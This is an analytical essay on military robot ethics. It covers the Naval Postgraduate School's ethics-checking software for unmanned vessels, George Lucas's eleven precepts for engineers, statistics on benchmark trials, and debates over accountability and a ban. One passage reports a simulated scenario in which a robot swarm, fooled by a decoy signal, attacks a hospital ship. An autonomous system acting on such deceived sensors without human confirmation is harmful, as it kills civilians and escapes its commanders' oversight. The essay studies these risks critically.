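Faulty sensors are a harder problem for the design. If the robot's navigation has drifted by a mile, it may be inside the sanctuary while its computed position is outside. The check then returns yes, the chase continues, and the top layer cannot detect the mistake. Testing all 18 sequences doesn't help, because the tests cover every combination of reports but not whether the reports are true.

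The same gap affects distinction. The 2013 paper said that engineers could program an unmanned vehicle "straightforwardly to never target civilians", but only after "setting aside" the general problems of identifying targets, which are most of the difficulty in distinction. The 2012 paper was more candid, conceding that a robot's encoded checks could not yet be expected to match human judgment about whether an action was ethical, and that much more research was needed. It suggested that even primitive checks might be better than none, but said that only operational experience could show whether they were.

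In April 2012 Lucas had advised engineers to stop talking about machine ethics, but the next year he co-wrote a paper with "ethics checking" in its title. According to the paper, the ethics stays with the humans who write and approve the orders, and the robot only observes limits on a normal mission. That is consistent with what Lucas had argued, so the objection is mostly to the word "ethics" in the title. But Lucas had objected to the same label on Arkin's "ethical governor".

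The paper's first "key insight" is that people in military units deal with these challenges "without ethical quandaries", by following orders and rules of engagement. This claim is harder to reconcile with Lucas's career, because the Navy would have had much less need for an ethics professor if it were generally true.

### The project without Lucas

The roboticists continued their work, but Lucas is not named on their later papers. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (2017) lists seven papers, reports and essays from 2011 to 2017, and only the 2013 paper names Lucas. Davis, Brutzman, McGhee and Curtis Blais, a colleague at the school, wrote a 2016 conference paper. The same four are the investigators on the school's later project page, *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*.

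Brutzman, Blais and Wu's main change in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (2020), a report funded by the arms maker Raytheon, was to adopt the third outcome, which the 2013 paper had only suggested. They call it an "exception". It can send the robot to a phase in which it holds and waits for instructions, which provides the request to headquarters that the 2013 example lacked.

The 2020 report sets out four missions of increasing difficulty. In the first, a robot helps recover a sailor who has fallen overboard. In the others, robots track a lifeboat, defend a merchant ship against pirates and respond to a decoy. The report proposes that robots qualify for such work in four levels, much as sailors qualify for their duties, from lifesaving close to the commander to lethal force against an enemy who uses deception.

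In the decoy mission, an enemy misleads the robots' sensors by having a hospital ship give off the electronic signals of a warship. Under orders to react immediately, a swarm of robots attacks the ship, and the report calls the attack a war crime. Under the second set of orders, a human must confirm what the target is and authorize lethal force, and the attack doesn't happen.

The scenario includes both outcomes by design, so it does not show that real officers, who would see some of the same false signals, would see through the trick. The report also calls for human control to hold up where an enemy disrupts communications, which is where confirmation would be hardest to get. A robot that cannot reach its commander would presumably have to hold fire, even if the target really was a warship. The scenario also weakens the case for starting at sea, since a single hospital ship brings back the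 problem of telling civilians from combatants.

Software now does some of the testing. In December 2020 a programmer, Jon Cefalu, demonstrated a Python program that runs through every variation of a mission and detects loops, according to the project's website, the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*. This makes it possible to test larger missions, but the person who approves the orders then relies on the program's results for sequences that nobody has read.

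The team also developed a formal vocabulary of missions, goals, limits and vehicles, with rules that software can apply to a set of orders. In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) explain that the software can reject a mission if the chosen vehicle cannot perform one of the goals or cannot recognize that it is about to break one of the limits. They claim that the software can also prove that no run of a valid mission breaks a limit. But they acknowledge assuming that a robot can interpret its situation well enough to know when a breach is imminent, so the method still did not address the sensor problem nine years after the paper with Lucas.

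There is no sign that anyone has tried the ethics checks at sea. The school had tested two robot submarines in open water, the six-foot or so Phoenix in the 1990s and the larger Aries in the 2000s. Both ran versions of the three-layer software, but Brutzman and colleagues wrote in 2020 that neither had run-time ethical constraints. By then the team had demonstrated the eight-phase man-overboard mission in a simulation with a person taking part.

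A year later, Brutzman and Blais (2021) described tests and simulation in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, a project summary for CRUSER, which helped fund the work. They wrote that the project was "building to perform field experimentation". The project's website, last updated in March 2024, describes no sea trial of the checks.

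## Eleven precepts that make ethics part of engineering work

The checks on the underwater robot apply to its orders and put no duty on the engineers who build it. Lucas (2013) took up the engineers' duties the same year in *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies*, an essay for the *Utah Law Review*. He argued that moral language had mostly confused the debate about new weapons. Some people use "ethics" to mean their own intuitions, others to mean good outcomes, and others to mean obeying the law. Many engineers regard ethicists as "fear-mongering, nay-saying Luddites".

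Lucas's remedy was to turn the main ethical concerns into design specifications. Engineers would build to them if they could, and otherwise stop until they could. In the case of the enemy boat laying mines beside two fishing boats, the designer of a recognition system can't test whether it meets a requirement to "respect civilians." A testable specification would be "misidentify no more than 3 vessels in 1,000 at two miles in haze," and the Navy can refuse to pay for a system that fails to meet it.

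The essay cites Lucas's chapter "Engineering, Ethics, and Industry", from Bradley Strawser's 2013 anthology *Killing by Remote Control*, for the claim that military robots need only be reliable, safe and lawful. Lucas had already proposed the central test in *Industrial Challenges of Military Robotics* (2011).

### Soft law in place of a treaty

Lucas did not want a treaty to impose these standards. *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*, a 2011 paper by Marchant, Allenby and nine colleagues, including Lucas and Ronald Arkin, had surveyed the alternatives. One was soft law, meaning agreed norms and codes of practice without the force of a treaty or statute. As Lucas describes it, people who develop and use a technology notice through their work where acceptable conduct ends, then write down what they agree on as best practice.

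Lucas offered the precepts as a summary of an "emerging consensus" and invited corrections. That phrase overstated the agreement, since some of the best-known participants in the debate wanted a ban. Several precepts call for prosecution, which soft law cannot provide. Without new statutes, the realistic way to enforce the precepts is through procurement, because an agency can write conditions into a contract.

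### The precepts

In brief, the eleven are:

1. **Mission legality.** A lawful and justified mission remains so when a machine replaces a person, unless the weapon or method is already illegal or evil in itself.
2. **Unnecessary risk.** A country owes its own forces every possible reduction of risk on such missions.
3. **Moral asymmetry of adversaries.** It does not owe its opponents a fair fight or equal technology.
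4. **Greatest proportional compliance.** Its forces must use the available means that promise the closest compliance with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement.
5. **The modified Arkin test.** A machine may work beside people or replace them if it demonstrably obeys the relevant law at least as reliably as they do in similar circumstances. If it promises both less risk to people and better compliance, using it is obligatory.
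6. **Nondelegation.** Nobody may leave the decision to attack with lethal force solely to a machine without human oversight, and the operators remain accountable.
7. **Due care.** Research, design and manufacturing must comply with precepts 1 to 5. Work done in good faith, with rigorous testing, counts as lawful and justifiable.
8. **Product liability.** If a machine malfunctions despite due care, product liability law applies, including compensation for deaths, injuries and damage.
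9. **Criminal negligence.** Engineers and companies that disregard the precepts willfully or through culpable ignorance commit a crime, possibly a war crime.
10. **Benchmarking.** Testers must set numerical benchmarks for human performance in advance, under the expected conditions of use, and the machine must meet or exceed them.
11. **Orientation and legal compliance.** Everyone involved must attend a seminar of at least eight hours on the precepts and sign a copy.

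### What an engineer would face

A robot might mistake a fishing boat for the minelayer and sink it. If its engineers tested it honestly and the error was the kind that random failure occasionally produces, the case is a matter of compensation. If they skipped the tests or faked the results, they could be tried in a national court or the International Criminal Court. Lucas also accepts the death penalty where local law provides for it in such a case.

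Both routes have obstacles in the United States, which is not a member of the International Criminal Court. The Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* also protects contractors from many lawsuits over design defects if they built to reasonably precise government specifications. Lucas wanted procurement officials to put the human benchmarks into requests for proposals and contracts, which could strengthen that defense.

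Anyone in a military service, company or laboratory who researches, designs, manufactures, buys or uses military unmanned systems would have to attend the seminar, then file the signed precepts with the authorities before continuing to work. Government agencies would sponsor the seminar and require it of their contractors. People who failed to comply would be liable under the criminal negligence precept for any phase of their work, including accidents.

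This last provision is hard to defend. Two engineers could do equally careful work on the same faulty part, and the one who missed the seminar would be open to prosecution for an accident that would otherwise lead only to compensation. The signature is useful because an engineer who has signed the precepts cannot later plead ignorance of them. But eight hours for eleven precepts leaves less than 45 minutes for each, enough to tell people the rules but not to give them much practice applying them.

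### How many trials would a benchmark take?

Benchmarking is the most useful precept to an engineer, and a made-up example shows how much work it involves. Suppose ship crews misidentify 3 in every 1,000 contacts, the vessels their sensors pick up. How many trials would a robot have to pass before its builders could say with 95% confidence that it does no worse?

If the robot's true error rate were also 3 in 1,000, it would have a 0.997 chance of getting any one contact right and a 0.997ⁿ chance of getting *n* in a row right. That chance falls to 5% at about 1,000 trials, so a robot that completes about 1,000 trials without a mistake has met the standard. With one mistake it would need about 1,580 trials, and with two about 2,100.

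This makes "no worse than people" a stricter test than it sounds. A robot exactly as good as the crews would fail the 1,000-trial version 95 times in 100. One that errs once in 1,000 contacts would still fail more often than not. A robot would have to be about thirty times better than the crews to have a 90% chance of passing. Lucas's wording, that the machine "can be shown to comply", puts the burden of proof on the builder. If critics had to prove that the robot was worse, many poor robots would pass.

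The human figure is also uncertain. If it came from 3 mistakes in 1,000 observed contacts, the crews' true rate could plausibly be from about 0.6 to 9 per 1,000. A cautious tester who used the low end would need nearly 5,000 error-free trials.

All of this assumes that the trials resemble war and that each presents a new case rather than repeating the same easy contact. Lucas compares people and machines "under similar circumstances", but human performance varies greatly with circumstances. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, makes the case for human judgment with a story that begins twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. A benchmark based on rested sailors on a test range would be too strict for that firefight, and one based on exhausted soldiers would be too lenient for an ordinary patrol.

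Current AI systems have a different weakness because they learn from examples. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that nobody can reliably predict how such systems will behave in conditions unlike their training. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, argues that the Pentagon lacks the tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be. An enemy would also look for cases that testers left out, as in the Monterey scenario of a hospital ship that gives off a warship's signals.

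Some important cases are rare. Marchant and colleagues recount that Iraqi soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War raised makeshift white flags to an unarmed drone. A robot could pass 1,000 trials at telling ships apart without encountering anyone trying to surrender to it.

### Where the precepts conflict

The Arkin test and the nondelegation precept can conflict. An armed underwater robot might identify submarines better than a crew does and keep that crew out of danger. Under the Arkin test, the Navy would have to use it. But the robot may be out of radio contact when it finds its target, and under the nondelegation precept it could not then attack on its own.

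The Navy could resolve the contradiction by using the Arkin test to decide whether to send the robot and nondelegation to decide how it operates, though Lucas does not spell this out. The Navy would then compare the crew with a robot that must hold fire when it cannot reach a commander, and might prefer the crew. It would still face pressure to drop the oversight, because a robot that doesn't have to wait for permission is often more effective.

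The due care precept requires compliance with precepts 1 to 5, which leaves out nondelegation. Read literally, it would let a company build a weapon that no human can interrupt and still have taken due care. The text is ambiguous, however, because the next sentence refers to "the above precepts", which would include nondelegation. Lucas may have thought of oversight as the operators' responsibility, but operators cannot oversee a weapon unless its designers provide the means.

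The product liability precept refers to due care "as defined in Precept 6", but due care is Precept 7. This is probably a drafting slip. If Lucas added the nondelegation precept late, due care would once have been number 6, and the phrase "Precepts 1–5" would have covered every precept before it. The error matters because engineers would have to sign the document on pain of prosecution.

### Who answers for the machine?

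Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher and co-founder of ICRAC, asked who would be responsible if an autonomous robot committed a war crime. He considered the programmer, the commander and the robot itself, and found serious difficulties with each. But in a 2010 interview, *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots*, he limited the problem to robots that might one day really make their own decisions. He compared a machine that only reacts to its surroundings to a landmine, where responsibility rests with whoever placed, ordered or designed it. Lucas's scripted robots are machines of this kind, so he and Sparrow largely agree about them.

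Peter Asaro, another philosopher in ICRAC, doubted that anyone could meaningfully punish a robot, since it cannot be deterred or rehabilitated. Lucas agrees, arguing that a machine has no intentions, so it cannot commit a war crime or be held accountable for one, and that existing law already covers the people who recklessly design, make or use it. He also credits Asaro with the idea behind the nondelegation precept, though the note gives his first name as Robert.

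Lucas proposes compensation without blame for deaths that nobody could have foreseen. The philosophers Simpson and Müller reach a compatible conclusion by considering the tolerance levels that engineers set for failure. They argue that some lethal malfunctions could be permissible, depending on what risks it is acceptable to impose on people. This is reasonable for a bridge, whose users benefit from it, but less convincing for a fishing crew who gain nothing from the robot and may have no practical way to sue its maker.

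Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, proposed classing lethal autonomous weapons with rape and biological weapons as *mala in se*, or evil in themselves. The mission legality precept makes an exception for such means, so if Wallach is right, it does not justify using these weapons. Lucas found the analogy far from obvious and wrote that Wallach relied on the "largely discredited objection that machines cannot be held accountable". But Lucas says in the same essay that machines cannot be held accountable, so he must mean that a ban does not follow from this. Calling the objection discredited was premature in any case, since the U.S. Naval Academy's *Just War Theory & Military Ethics* page describes the responsibility gap as one of the most popular arguments of principle against autonomous weapons.

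### Would a ban work better?

Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity* called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Lucas called the report well intentioned but poorly informed on technical details. He argued that a ban would be unenforceable and could hold back robots for natural disasters and humanitarian crises. He replied similarly to ICRAC that governments and groups with little regard for international law would ignore a ban and thereby weaken respect for the law.

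The enforcement argument applies at least as strongly to Lucas's own proposal, because anyone who would ignore a treaty would also ignore a voluntary code. The worry about rescue robots is also weak, unless a ban covered research that those robots share with weapons. Sparrow was no more optimistic than Lucas about a quick treaty. In the interview, he doubted that the United States or Israel would accept limits while they were ahead, and suggested starting with agreements between pairs of rivals on the range, munitions, loiter time and autonomy of their robots.

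### Should engineers do this work at all?

In a later paper, Sparrow asked whether engineers should work on military robots at all when many human needs are more urgent. In the interview he had separated the ethics of using a weapon from the ethics of developing it. Once a robot can do a dangerous job, it may be wrong to send a person instead, but building the robot may still have been wrong if its existence makes war more likely.

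The precepts do not address this objection. They assume a lawful mission and cover how to carry it out, and under them an engineer who takes due care is not at fault. Lucas came closest to answering the objection a decade later in *From Future War to Future Peace* (2024), a critique of books by Robert Latiff, a retired Air Force general. He argued that wars have political and economic causes, and that nobody can point to one that happened because someone had built remotely piloted aircraft or precision weapons. He added that Galileo, "like most engineers", happily took the Venetian navy's money for the telescope.

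In 2010, Sparrow had cited American drone strikes in Pakistan and northern Africa as evidence that governments use force more readily when no pilot is at risk. Lucas is right that it's very hard to prove what would have happened without a weapon, but this uncertainty doesn't support his more confident claim that technology plays no part in how often wars occur. The objection is still current. In September 2026, Elke Schwarz argued in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* that we should ask whether present conduct is likely to lead to a more violent future, rather than what would make weapons legally compliant.

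### Lucas's later views

Lucas returned to engineers' duties in *Law, Ethics and Emerging Military Technologies* (2023), which looks at professional norms that oblige engineers and officers to avoid reckless endangerment and criminal negligence, and at how their professions might improve these voluntary constraints. The book puts more weight on the profession's own codes than the 2013 essay did. Its last chapter is "Law and Ethics for Defense Industries and Engineers".

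The fourth chapter, "When Robots Rule the Waves", shares its title with a talk Sparrow gave in Monterey in March 2015. According to the abstract in *CRUSER Colloquium* (2015), Sparrow asked whether an armed robot at sea is a vessel or a weapon, and what duties it has to people lost at sea. He saw several such questions as significant barriers to using these robots in some roles, which challenged Lucas's view that the sea was the easiest setting for them.

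By 2024 Lucas sounded more worried about AI than he had in Monterey. In his critique of Latiff, he wrote that the military's growing reliance on AI posed "a clear and present danger" through accidents and political misperceptions. He called for rigorous testing of AI-enhanced weapons throughout their working lives, "for the first time", with clear responsibility for fixing their faults. This is close to the precepts on due care and benchmarking, and "for the first time" suggests he did not think anyone had put them into practice. He pointed to work at the United Nations and at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, whose standards body, IEEE SA, has published a framework for determining human responsibility throughout the life of a military system.

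The same year, Lucas and five co-authors argued in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Planning and Operations* (Cole, Howard and colleagues, 2024) that ethical use of AI brings military advantage, partly by making it easier to work with allies and private companies. Lucas does not appear to have made a public statement on engineers' duties in 2025 or 2026.

### What training engineers must have now

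No course like Lucas's seminar seems to be compulsory. Even after its 2023 revision, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons did not require the engineers who design them to take an ethics course.

Augier and Porchia, in *AI in Military Education*, wrote in November 2026 that the department wants a "responsible AI-ready force" and that its schools have a role in producing one, but they are concerned with educating warfighters. The Special Competitive Studies Project (2025), a think tank, proposed a framework that places legal and ethical questions before development and gives education and training their own stage.

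It is unclear whether the Naval Postgraduate School requires an ethics course of the engineering students who work on unmanned systems.
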